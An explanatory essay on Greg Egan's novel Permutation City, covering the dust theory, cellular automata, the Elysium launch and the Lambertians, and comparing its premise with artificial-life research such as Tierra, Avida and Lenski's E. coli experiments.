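# The Autoverse and the Lambertians in Greg Egan's Permutation City

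## What happens in Permutation City before the Lambertians appear?

*Permutation City* (1994), by Greg Egan, is a science-fiction novel about people who live on as computer models and a simulated chemistry in which new life evolves. Orion published it in London under its Millennium imprint, and it won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award in 1995. Egan, an Australian, adapted parts of it from "Dust", a story published in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* in July 1992. Part One takes place on Earth, mostly in Sydney, in 2045 and from 2050 onwards, and leads up to the launch of an artificial universe. Part Two, in which the insect-like Lambertians appear, takes place inside that universe some seven thousand years later.

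Paul Durham, a Sydney insurance salesman who has spent ten years in a psychiatric ward, plans the universe. Maria Deluca, a freelance programmer in the same city, designs the living world inside it, at first without knowing that anyone intends to run it. Durham gets the money from very rich people whose bodies have died and who now exist as Copies, Egan's word for conscious computer models of scanned humans. They are paying for a sanctuary, called Elysium in Part Two.

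Durham's universe, Elysium, runs two separate programs: a virtual city for the Copies, and Planet Lambert, a world that follows the rules of Egan's simulated chemistry, the Autoverse. Both run on one grid of simulated processors, but the city contains no Autoverse atoms and the Copies do not live on the planet. Some summaries blur this distinction. Fantasy Literature's review of *Permutation City*, for example, describes the Copies enjoying their immortality in a universe "based in the Autoverse". Ross Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000) treats the two as distinct worlds with different kinds of inhabitant. The plot depends on the difference, because the trouble that eventually brings Elysium down starts in one program and spreads to the other.

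### Copies

In Part One, chapter 3, Egan traces Copies back to medicine. Surgeons rehearsed operations on software bodies, and drug companies tested doses on them. By 2020 scanners could map single neurons in a living brain, and in 2024 a Boston neurosurgeon named John Vines ran the first fully conscious Copy, a model of himself. The Copy began by saying that the experience was like being buried alive, and it asked to get out.

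A Copy's organs, such as the liver, thyroid gland and brain, are sub-programs that encode how each organ behaves without simulating its atoms. Programmers wrote in this behaviour directly from medical knowledge. Egan sums up the approach in chapter 1 as "All physiology, no physics." The software models the brain in the most detail and the surroundings in very little. In the prologue, it traces light rays backwards from a Copy's simulated retinas to find out what it needs to compute. When the Copy turns his back on a Bosch poster, the software reduces the poster to a single grey rectangle. Even with these shortcuts, the best hardware runs a Copy seventeen times slower than a living brain.

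All this computing costs money, and other people want the same machines. In chapter 1, a weather-control project called Operation Butterfly buys all the computing power traded on the planet, at six hundred times the highest price Maria's terminal is set to bid. Copies who rent their processors stop until it finishes. A few of the richest Copies own their hardware, but Durham finds customers among them too, by asking what would happen to that hardware in a long enough stretch of bad luck.

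### What the dust theory claims

Durham's interest in Copies is philosophical. By the prologue he has made four Copies of himself, and all four shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking. He prevents the fifth from shutting itself down, then persuades it to take part in a series of experiments. A second version of the Copy receives identical sensations and serves as a control.

A computer normally works out a Copy's complete state once for every millisecond of the Copy's own time. In the experiments of chapter 3, Durham lengthens this interval while the Copy counts to ten, first to five milliseconds, then to ten, and eventually to ten seconds. At ten seconds, the whole count falls between two complete descriptions of the Copy's brain. The Copy feels nervous but otherwise notices nothing. In chapter 6, Durham returns to millisecond steps and changes the order in which the computer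 works them out. He runs them backwards, then the odd-numbered ones before the even, then every tenth, and finally in a pseudo-random order. The Copy still experiences counting from one to ten as usual.

In chapter 9, the Copy concludes that the pattern of his mental states is enough by itself to produce his experience. The machine had run those states in an order like DBCEA, yet he had lived them as ABCDE. He reasons that a mind therefore does not depend on the causal chain found in an ordinary brain, where each thought helps to cause the next. If he is right, the pattern needs no special machine. According to this idea, called the dust theory, a conscious experience exists wherever its pattern can be found among events scattered across space and time, even if those events are unrelated and out of order. Farnell quotes the novel's description of the underlying universe: "No space, no time;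 just a set of random events."

The Copy himself raises the obvious objection that, by the same reasoning, every big enough lump of rock contains Michelangelo's *David*. He answers that a statue needs somebody outside it to see where the marble stops and the air begins, whereas a world with an observer in it has someone inside to connect the scattered pieces. The reply is clever, but it assumes that those pieces already amount to an observer.

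The experiments support the theory much less than Durham would like. In chapter 3, the Copy complains that anyone who solves the same equations in two ways must get the same answer, and Durham cheerfully writes (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3) on the screen. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers first posted in 2007, Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing. He also admits that they are almost certainly impossible as written, because no computer could reach the state at ten seconds without working through the thousands of states before it. He suggests that the machine could first compute the skipped states in some obscure encoding, then produce the ordinary versions in any order. But that version still contains an orderly chain of causes under another description, and anyone who thinks minds need real causation can point to it.

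Several readers have put roughly that objection to Egan. He replies that, on the dust theory, causality is just correlations between states, so the objection assumes what is in dispute. He knows of no purely logical refutation of the theory, but he doesn't take it very seriously, for an empirical reason. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, arrangements in which chaos surrounds the observers would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one, yet the world we see obeys simple, uniform laws. This seems the better objection, since it doesn't depend on a theory of causation.

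### Cellular automata and the Garden of Eden

Durham believes the theory partly because of his own life. The Copy of 2045 remembers a father who died and left him a chain of shops. A background check in chapter 8 turns up a different man, whose parents ran a delicatessen and who entered Blacktown Hospital in 2035 with a delusional illness. Surgeons operated on his brain in November 2045 and declared the operation a complete success. This could be the history of a patient who imagined the experiments, but Durham thinks he really was the Copy. He thinks that after the machine stopped, the Copy's experience continued in the dust as the life of a man with a medical explanation for his memories. He thinks this has happened to him many times, and in a line that Farnell quotes, he wonders whether he is "Twenty-three times removed" from being human.

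Nothing Durham could find on Earth would show which of these explanations is right, because they all fit the same evidence. So he wants to wake up in a world with only one possible past, and he turns to cellular automata for this.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which holds one of a fixed set of values. At every step all the cells change together, and each works out its new value by the same rule from its own value and its neighbours' values. Take a row of six cells that can hold 0 or 1. Let the rule be that a cell becomes 1 if at least two out of three cells (itself, its left neighbour and its right neighbour) hold 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Anything beyond the ends of the row counts as 0. Start with

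0 1 1 0 1 0

The fourth cell holds 0, but both its neighbours hold 1, so it becomes 1. The fifth holds 1 between two 0s, so it becomes 0. The other four keep their values, and the next row is

0 1 1 1 0 0

The rule can never produce the row 1 0 0 0 0 0. The first cell has nothing on its left, so it can only become 1 if it and the second cell both held 1 a step earlier. But then the second cell also had two 1s to count, so it would have become 1 as well. The same is true of any row that begins 1 0. Somebody can type such a row in by hand, but no earlier row leads to it, so mathematicians call it a Garden-of-Eden configuration.

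Durham plans to start a universe in a Garden of Eden state. If he later finds himself inside it and can trace its history step by step back to that state, he believes the dust will contain only one past that accounts for his experience. This would rule out waking up in a hospital and prove that he is sane.

The toy row also exposes a flaw in this. The rule leaves 0 1 1 1 0 0 unchanged, so that row has at least two possible predecessors, itself and 0 1 1 0 1 0, and someone who found it could not tell which came before. Six cells allow 64 different rows, and each has exactly one successor. If even one row can never appear as a successor, the 64 rows share at most 63 successors, so at least two rows must have the same one. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved a counterpart for infinite grids, where simple counting no longer works. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that, as a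 consequence, any rule that allows a Garden-of-Eden configuration also allows states with more than one possible history. Egan added this to his page in December 2009.

The theorem guarantees that states with more than one possible predecessor exist somewhere, but not that Durham's own history passes through one. Still, he claimed that his past would be the only possible one, so he would have to show that every state along the way had a single predecessor, and he never does.

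### The plan for Elysium

The automaton he chooses is the TVC universe, named after Turing, von Neumann and Chiang. Patterns on its grid act as computer processors, which build more processors at the edge, so the machine grows without end. Copies inside it therefore have an ever-growing supply of hardware, instead of competing for a limited supply as they do on Earth.

Durham needs real computers only to start the simulation. According to the dust theory, once the opening moments have fixed the pattern, it continues by its own rules whether or not a machine keeps calculating it. He can then switch everything off without the people inside noticing. A sceptical reader might ask why he needs even the opening moments if every possible pattern supposedly exists already. Egan has often heard a related question, which is why anyone who takes the theory seriously should care what they achieve. He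 answers that some people would become passive and others would not, and that he chose the more interesting story.

Durham asks for two million ecus (the European currency unit before the euro). In chapter 2 he offers one wealthy Copy a second version of himself "entirely out of harm's way", but won't explain where until the Copy has tried a small experiment on his own mind. By chapter 5 other clients have paid, and Durham has ordered a city from Malcolm Carter, a well-known designer of virtual places. It will cover thousands of square kilometres, with hundreds of thousands of artificial pedestrians, zoos that run the latest animal-behaviour software, and a waterfall larger than any on Earth.

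Such a city contains only what programmers put there, which becomes a problem for people who expect to live for ever with no outside world to visit. Eventually they will have met everyone and seen everything they or their designers could think of. Durham wants them to have something truly alien to discover, and Farnell counts this wish to meet an "alien Other" among the book's main concerns. More patchwork software would not provide anything alien. As Maria argues in chapter 10, a Copy's body shows only the biology somebody entered by hand, with no deeper laws beneath it. The Autoverse, which a character named Max Lambert invented, is a three-dimensional cellular automaton. Its few simple rules produce everything from the atoms upwards, so life there could develop in ways nobody programmed.

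Durham notices Maria when she gets a simulated bacterium to adapt to a new food, which Autoverse enthusiasts had been trying to do for sixteen years. She has no paid work and wants to raise the money to have her dying mother scanned. When they meet in a Sydney café in chapter 10, Durham asks her for "a seed for a biosphere", meaning one simple organism and a description of a lifeless planet of about thirty million square kilometres where the organism might evolve into higher forms. He offers her thirty thousand dollars for six months' work, plus up to thirty thousand more in computer time.

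Durham does not tell Maria that he intends to run the Autoverse planet. He calls the project an aid to a thought experiment, a sketch of a proof that Autoverse life could become as rich as life on Earth. Maria finds this odd but believable, because a computer able to run an Autoverse planet would have to be far bigger than the planet itself. That is true of any computer on Earth, but Durham has in mind one that never stops growing. Maria learns of his plan when a fraud investigation into Durham leads her to confront him.

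### The launch

According to SuperSummary's study guide, a clinic scans Maria so that a Copy of her can travel with the others, and she and Durham start the TVC automaton from his flat. They watch Durham's Copy, now inside, run fifty quick experiments to check that the new universe obeys its rules. After ten hours the money for computer time runs out and the simulation halts. Maria deletes her scan file and Durham deletes everything else, so nothing on Earth is still computing Elysium. That night Durham kills himself, convinced that his Copy has become immortal.

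## Could minds evolve in a digital chemistry?

Durham's plan requires one kind of simulated bacterium to have descendants that can think. Nobody in the novel has seen anything like that happen. Maria's one small success came with *Autobacterium lamberti*, a bacterium that Lambert built from Autoverse molecules. One of her strains adapted to live on an unfamiliar sugar called mutose. When Egan was writing, a few researchers had begun trying to evolve organisms on real computers. Others have continued that work for more than thirty years, producing a fair amount of evidence to compare with his premise.

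Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, named this field artificial life in the late 1980s. Farnell quotes his view that life is "a property of the organization of matter", whatever the matter is. If Langton is right, a bacterium made of Autoverse atoms could be as alive as one in a petri dish. His definition leaves open whether a particular set of rules will produce such organisation, and how far it would then evolve.

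### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray tried something close to what Durham has in mind. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he, like Maria, built the first organism by hand instead of trying to start life from nothing, and then left it to evolve. He hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago.

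Ray's world, Tierra, was an imaginary computer simulated on a real one. He invented it partly because ordinary machine code is brittle, in that almost any random change to a program stops it working. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, and programs located places in memory by searching for matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. The ancestor program was 80 instructions long. It located the markers at its two ends, calculated its length, allocated a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy running. Random bit flips caused mutations. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine Ray called the reaper began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone.

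Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One arose when a flipped bit turned a marker in the middle of a creature's code into a copy of the end marker. The creature then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring that lacked the copying routine. These couldn't reproduce alone, but they could run a neighbour's copying routine. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance. Some hosts mutated so that any parasite that used their copying routine would from then on copy the host's code instead of its own. These hosts drove the parasites extinct. Some of their descendants could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and tiny cheats, one of them 27 instructions long, exploited this.

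Ray planned none of this, and it is probably the best real-world support for Durham's belief that a simple seed can surprise its maker. The parasites also helped preserve variety. When Ray put creatures of 20 different sizes together and switched off mutation, only eight sizes survived. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 16 survived, counting the parasite.

Ray thought Tierra showed open-ended evolution, the kind that keeps producing new sorts of organism without settling into a fixed or repeating state. His longest runs make this doubtful. Creatures of around 80 instructions dominated for hundreds of millions of executed instructions, then gave way quite suddenly to creatures of 400 to 800. Two communities in which still longer genomes took over soon died out, probably because the programs had become too long to copy accurately. One run that favoured large creatures did produce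 genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, but a long program isn't necessarily complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierran organisms in a run that favoured neither large nor small ones, and found that it didn't increase as the organisms grew. He points out that growing complexity and endless novelty, both of which Durham needs, may be different things, although most people equate them.

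### How a complex function evolved in Avida

The programs in Tierra mostly evolved new ways of getting copied. The Lambertians' ancestors would have to evolve other kinds of abilities, and in stages. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system of self-copying programs, to study how that can happen. They started each population with 3,600 copies of an ancestral program 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing.

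Programs in Avida compete for energy, which here means the right to execute instructions. A program could get more energy by reading in strings of 32 bits and outputting the right answer to any of nine logic problems. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's language contains only one logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A program has to use it at least five times to compute EQU. Solving one of the easiest problems doubled a program's energy supply, while solving EQU multiplied it by 32.

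The runs lasted for nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of replication, and 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of those instructions stopped it from working. The previous mutation had knocked out an easier function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that had evolved EQU, EQU disappeared.

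In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU. None of these evolved it, even though they went through more different programs on average than the first 50 had. When the researchers withdrew the rewards for only one or two of the easier problems, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. So evolving EQU depended on rewards for some easier problems, but not on any particular one.

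Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had rigged the experiment. They reply that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that natural selection can build complex things, but it helps Durham less, because people chose Avida's nine problems and set larger rewards for harder ones. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* makes a related criticism, that Avida's organisms don't interact directly and need a task from outside to keep their evolution from stagnating. Nobody sets tasks on Planet Lambert, so its chemistry, its climate and the other organisms would have to keep offering a useful next step, all the way up to intelligence.

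### The bacteria that came to eat citrate

Lenski has also studied evolution in living bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor and began growing them in flasks with a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so the flasks held a large supply of food that the bacteria couldn't use. This makes the experiment the closest real parallel to Maria's work with mutose.

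*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), by Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski, reports that for more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. One population was using it by generation 31,500. The team had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. They found no citrate-eaters among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor. Restarts from after about generation 20,000 produced them significantly more often, which suggests that some earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve. Later genetic work by Blount, Lenski and others found that the bacteria had duplicated an existing gene for a citrate transporter, and that the new copy sat beside a switch that is active when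 oxygen is present.

The long wait may be largely due to the conditions in the flasks. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that selecting directly for growth on citrate produced 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. On either account, a bacterium's switch to a new food is believable, and Maria's result requires little more than that. But the real bacteria made the switch by reusing a part they already had, and after more than 70,000 generations all twelve populations still consist of single-celled bacteria.

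### Replicators from random code

Ray, Lenski and Maria all start with an organism that can reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying programs would appear without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and did not score or reward any of them. In every round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and cut it in two again. Code and data shared the same bytes, so programs could overwrite themselves and each other.

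Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, this happened in only three runs out of 1,000, so the original random bytes had rarely contained a working replicator. But the result depended heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicator appeared after billions of executions, although one written by hand would often spread through the soup. The shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose spontaneously even in a variant of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes.

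Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and rewrite one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, weakened that claim in *BFF*. Using a test that detects replicators directly, they found that the soup produced its first one after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing bytes completely at random took 29 million. But when they adjusted the draw so that half the bytes were valid commands, it took only 450,000 programs, and a further small adjustment reduced that to 94,000. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread, but it does not seem especially effective at producing one.

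Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined a random soup with problems like Avida's. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. An incorrect program had a 30 per cent chance of being picked to interact with another, and a correct one had a 100 per cent chance, minus a deduction for slow calculation. Whether a program then copied itself depended on its own code. Replication and calculation both evolved. The early replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions and crowded out the programs that could calculate, until they were replaced by more compact replicators that had room for calculation too. In a few runs, programs evolved to use an input value to distinguish the polynomial test from an ordinary interaction, and stopped early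 during tests, which reduced the deduction.

Stepping stones were as important here as in Avida. With the niches sealed off from one another, the programs solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials such as 3*x* + 2. When one pairing in twenty could draw its partner from any niche, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for harder ones. Cicala and colleagues attribute the limit on what the programs could solve to the 32-byte maximum and the lack of any means for programs to cooperate. They also found that a version with copying built in solved more of the hard problems, which suggests that Maria was sensible to supply a working bacterium.

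### Creatures in cellular automata

The systems described so far consist of computer instructions, whereas the Autoverse is a cellular automaton. The existing systems most like it belong to Lenia, a family of automata that extends Conway's Game of Life (a grid of on-off cells) to continuous space, time and values. Under most Lenia rules, patterns either spread without limit or vanish. *Flow-Lenia* (2022) adds a law that conserves mass, and nearly all the resulting patterns stay compact. Each patch of matter also carries its own settings for the update rule, so several "species" can share a grid.

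The settings are a clever shortcut, but they make Flow-Lenia less like the Autoverse, where every atom follows the same rule and organisms differ only in how their atoms are arranged. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) reports that many of its creatures are static or slow, although random searches found some with complex movements. The paper also applies a measure of evolutionary activity, which broadly tracks whether new components persist and spread. This measure could distinguish runs under different conditions, such as with or without food. The paper recommends the emergence of agency and cognition as a subject for future study.

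Researchers have also begun to automate the search for promising rules. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, ran many candidate worlds and passed pictures of them to CLIP, an AI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. They could then score a world for open-endedness:

score = average over times *T* of the greatest similarity between the picture at *T* and any earlier picture

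Worlds that keep looking new score lower than worlds that repeat themselves, so the search looks for low scores. It found automata that keep changing much as the Game of Life does. But a low score shows only that a world's pictures keep differing from earlier ones, as measured by a model trained on human images and captions. Nothing in the world has to reproduce or adapt. Kumar and colleagues accept that open-endedness is subjective, and they cite an argument by Stepney and Hickinbotham that, by definition, nobody can quantify it.

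*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second AI model that proposes new targets as the search proceeds. This may well produce stranger creatures, but it also brings in novelty from a model trained on human culture, whereas Durham wanted novelty to arise on the planet itself.

### What it would cost to replay evolution

Perhaps these worlds are too small. Tierra's whole memory held 60,000 instructions, while early life on Earth had an ocean to evolve in. Two well-known estimates suggest what a run on Earth's scale would take.

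In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the argument that engineers could create intelligence by repeating evolution on a computer. They counted only the computation needed to simulate nervous systems, and assumed 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years. Simulating that in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. Even the low figure amounts to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations. They thought another century of hardware improvement would not be enough, although a more efficient search might avoid much of evolution's waste.

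Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the world. For her "evolution anchor", she estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations over about 10¹⁶ seconds. She gave this anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, and AI has since advanced in a different way, relying heavily on human writing.

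For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which was among the largest published estimates for any model. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger, and Shulman and Bostrom's lowest is about 600 billion times larger. Later training runs may well have used more, but a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would still fall short of Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure by a factor of about 6 billion.

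Planet Lambert would take far more computation, because the Autoverse has to simulate atoms, not just neurons. If Autoverse atoms were about as small and as tightly packed as those in rock, the top kilometre of the planet Durham ordered would contain more than 10⁴⁵ of them. Updating each atom once would take more than ten thousand times as much computation as Cotra's total for all of evolution. Egan gets round this with the ever-growing TVC universe.

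### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of intelligence on Earth is only weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose it evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or alternatively on one in a trillion. If the universe has enough planets, intelligent observers will exist in both cases, and all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Finding that it evolved on ours therefore does little to show which number is nearer the truth.

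Philosophers dispute how little our own existence tells us about how easily intelligence evolves. Some hold that a person's existence is a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist, which would support the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence less biased by our being here to observe it, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that the later steps towards intelligence weren't a fluke. It is weaker evidence about earlier steps that both lines share, such as the origin of complex cells.

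The Elysians are in a better position because they would exist even if life on Planet Lambert had never got beyond bacteria. The Lambertians' evolution therefore gives them evidence about how readily Autoverse life becomes intelligent. Readers of the novel can't use that evidence, because Egan chose the outcome.

### From the seed to the Lambertians

The case for the early stages of evolution looks sound. The bacterium Maria supplies can already reproduce, and if some of its descendants survive their mutations, selection should improve them. New foods and functions are plausible where mutation can reach a useful intermediate step. Results from Tierra suggest that parasites and other unplanned ways of life are also quite likely, at least in a world where organisms can access each other's machinery.

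Egan has to assume the most about the long stretch between self-replication and intelligence. None of these artificial systems has gone from self-copying units to bodies with specialised cells, nervous systems, and finally creatures that build theories. Earth is the only known example of the complete sequence, which took billions of years. Nobody has shown that the Autoverse's chemistry, unlike ours, would keep producing useful steps. SUBLEQ gives reason for caution, because replicators can survive in it but never arise on their own.

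The Lambertians may still be possible, because small, short experiments can't show what would evolve on an entire planet over billions of years, and no computer on Earth could run a simulation that large. Egan's premise is a reasonable extrapolation from Tierra up to the appearance of the first parasites. Beyond that, it rests on the untested assumption that a large enough simulation would evolve minds.

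## Who are the Lambertians, and how do they reject their creators' explanation?

In the novel, Maria's seed does produce minds. Her Copy learns this in chapter 23, when she wakes in Elysium and Durham's Copy tells her that seven thousand years have passed since the launch. He had promised to wake her only if life on Planet Lambert failed and the Elysians needed her to work on the seed again. He says that life has succeeded, and that he couldn't let her sleep through the first meeting with the planet's inhabitants. The Elysians have given the Autoverse so much computing power that about three billion years have passed on the planet, or more than 400,000 for every year in Elysium.

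Maria suspects that Durham has stolen her scan file and is faking everything. He shows her a computer that instantly solves equations she had designed to take years, but this doesn't convince her, because anyone who controls her surroundings could put any numbers on the screen. The planet is harder to dismiss because it has 690 million living species, all descended from the bacterium she designed, and Durham offers her a record of every mutation. She accepts that nobody could have designed so much and that it must have evolved.

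### The species

The Lambertians look like shiny black insects, but they have four legs, five body segments and no mouth. A Lambertian puts its food into a cavity under its wings, where sticky bristles hold it while enzymes dissolve it. Its whole stomach is a droplet hanging in the open air. Maria tells Durham that he might have come up with something more plausible, and he agrees.

The Lambertians have only one sex. Any two of them can inject DNA into a cell in the stem of certain shrubs, and the cell turns into something between a cyst and an egg. The plant feeds the embryo without being harmed, and after hatching, the young scatter the plant's seeds. Lambertian ancestors acquired part of this mechanism from a plant virus a billion years earlier.

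Durham says the Lambertians' nervous system is about ten times as complex as a human one. Their neurons are roughly the size of ours, but each carries many signals at once, along thousands of conducting molecules. Where two neurons meet, they can exchange 2,744 different chemical messengers, because each messenger has three sub-units and each sub-unit comes in fourteen forms (14 × 14 × 14). Each messenger fits only its own receptor, so the channels don't interfere with one another. Durham remarks that he and Maria can't claim any molecular basis for their own thoughts, since the Elysians still run on the old patchwork models of the human body.

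Despite their intelligence, the Lambertians own almost nothing. They have no buildings, fire or wheels. They herd mites for food, and many still die young from disease or predators. But they eat well, because they worked out long ago how their population rises and falls and learned to even out the swings.

### Science by dancing

Lambertians do their theoretical work in teams. A team hovers over a meadow and dances, and the pattern of its movements is a mathematical model of whatever it wants to explain. No individual can invent, test or pass on a model alone. After taking part in a successful dance, a Lambertian can fill any position in the next performance, but it can never think the idea over by itself.

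Dancing also tests the theory. Lambertians are born with a sense of what makes an explanation acceptable, and they find it almost physically impossible to act against that sense. When a theory conflicts with it, the dancers lose the pattern and the swarm drifts apart. When a theory satisfies it, neighbouring teams take up the dance, and if they can keep dancing long enough, they remember the theory. Messengers then carry it to other communities, but they forget a weak theory on the way.

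In chapter 26 Maria sees two old recordings of astronomers at work. Her hosts are Dominic Repetto and Alisa Zemansky, two Elysians born after the launch, who lead the Contact Group with Durham. In one recording, a team tests the idea that the planet stands still and everything else circles it, and the dance collapses. In the other, made a few years later, the sun is at the centre and the dance holds. Maria takes this for the Lambertian Copernicus and asks how long they needed to get to Newton. "That *was* Newton," Zemansky tells her. The dancers couldn't express the shapes of the orbits without including a reason for them, so they arrived at the laws of motion and gravity in the same theory. The work had taken teams across the planet about ten years.

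The Lambertians ignored the sky until they could model it. They had no myths about it, because an untestable story would have affected them like a hallucination. Durham says creators are likewise "a non-subject" for them at present. They have no religion that the Elysians could fit into, and no tradition of disbelief.

In chapter 28, Egan says outright that the Lambertians' swarms are not communal minds, although Farnell describes a "hive-as-organism" that erases the division between the communal and the individual. Each Lambertian is conscious, knows that it will die, and has a simpler private language of sounds, scents and movements for talking about its intentions, its past and other Lambertians' lives. There are no queens or workers, all Lambertians are fertile, and the young usually fly hundreds of kilometres to join a community other than the one they hatched in. A swarm is perhaps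 more like a research group that can only think together than a hive.

### What they know and what they are looking for

By the time Maria wakes, the Lambertians have known for three hundred years that their world contains thirty-two kinds of atom. They know the atoms' relative masses and how the atoms combine, and they have calculated the melting and boiling points of most of the elements without purifying any of them. They understand mutation and natural selection, and they have guessed that some large molecule carries their genes. They don't know that every atom is a pattern in a cellular automaton.

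The Lambertians are also working out how their planets formed. Their models start with a cloud of gas and dust, and they are close to finding its exact composition, but nothing they know explains why it held those particular amounts of each element. Physicists on Earth can trace the elements back to the Big Bang and to nuclear reactions inside stars, but the Autoverse has neither, and the Lambertians' sun is its only star. The cloud existed only in a crude simulation that somebody ran before the launch to help lay out a plausible set of planets. The Lambertians are now recovering the settings of that simulation.

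For the past twenty years, dozens of teams have also been looking for something simpler beneath the thirty-two atoms. Some of their theories look promising, but none has yet produced a dance that lasts long enough for messengers to carry it anywhere.

### The argument over contact

In chapter 24, about eight thousand Elysians gather in the city's Town Hall to decide whether to tell the Lambertians the truth. A resolution passed in 3052 forbids contact until the Lambertians have built computers and used them to run artificial life as sophisticated as the Autoverse. Repetto asks the meeting to overturn it. He argues that building computers is the wrong test for a species that can already speak in mathematical models. The Lambertians want to know where they came from, and no answer exists inside the Autoverse. In his view, the Elysians have a duty to provide one.

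Elaine Sanderson, one of the founders and a former US Attorney General, opposes him. She wants the Elysians to wait until the Lambertians have thought of creators for themselves, explored the idea thoroughly and grown impatient for proof. She says that if aliens had come to Earth when people first looked up at the sky and wondered, people would have taken them for gods. By the early twenty-first century, people had been discussing alien visitors for decades and could have met them as equals. She wants the same for the Lambertians. She doesn't want to deceive them, and is glad that the Elysians dropped an early plan to arrive in spaceships and pose as explorers from another star.

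Of the 307 speakers who follow, 162 back Repetto, 140 back Sanderson and five take no clear side, but the audience votes for Sanderson by a ten per cent margin. The Contact Group may now approach the Lambertians only once the Lambertians have come up with the idea of creators independently. Durham later tells Maria that his side had wanted this all along and got it by asking for much more, but his claim turns out to be untrue.

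In the speeches Egan reports, the two sides disagree about timing and manners. Neither asks what will happen if the Lambertians hear the truth and don't believe it. Repetto thinks the Lambertians already have the concepts to understand their origins. Sanderson wonders only how many more centuries they will take to guess the truth.

In chapter 26, Repetto has been constructing cellular-automaton theories of the kind he hopes the Lambertians will reach, and testing them on partial models of Lambertian brains, which he keeps unconscious for ethical reasons. None has passed, but he calls the results inconclusive because he may not have stated the theories as a Lambertian would. Maria asks what happens if the Lambertians settle on a completely different theory that is wrong but fits all the data. After an awkward silence, Durham admits that this could happen and says they'll have to wait and see.

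During the debate Repetto also warns, "We mustn't judge them by anthropomorphic standards", a line critics often take as the moral of the episode. He means that the Elysians shouldn't expect the Lambertians to pass through human stages of technology, and he uses the point to argue for contact. In chapter 28, Maria reaches a broader version of this point when she looks for signs of how Lambertians feel about death. They leave corpses where they fall. She finds no evidence of grief, and nothing that clearly corresponds to human pain or any other human emotion. An injured Lambertian knows it is injured and acts to limit the damage, but no flood of chemicals changes its mood. She concludes that describing their inner life in human terms would be as false as the colours the viewing software gives to atoms.

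Farnell combines the two remarks into a single quotation and says that the Elysians bring about the disaster by ignoring it. This is a fair judgment of the expedition, but combining the remarks obscures the irony that Repetto, who gives the warning in public, goes on to help plan a visit that relies on the Lambertians reacting as the Elysians would like.

### The first failures

Two Copies, Peer and Kate, have lived inside the city's software since the launch without the Elysians' knowledge. Peer reprograms himself every few decades to love a new hobby, and Kate is his partner. In chapter 27 Peer disappears for twenty-nine days. Kate searches and finds that no program anywhere is running him. He returns with a pad containing about a hundred pages of beetle drawings, signed "Sir William Baxter, FRS", and doesn't remember making them. Kate has never come across a basic software failure before,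 and Egan doesn't say what caused this one.

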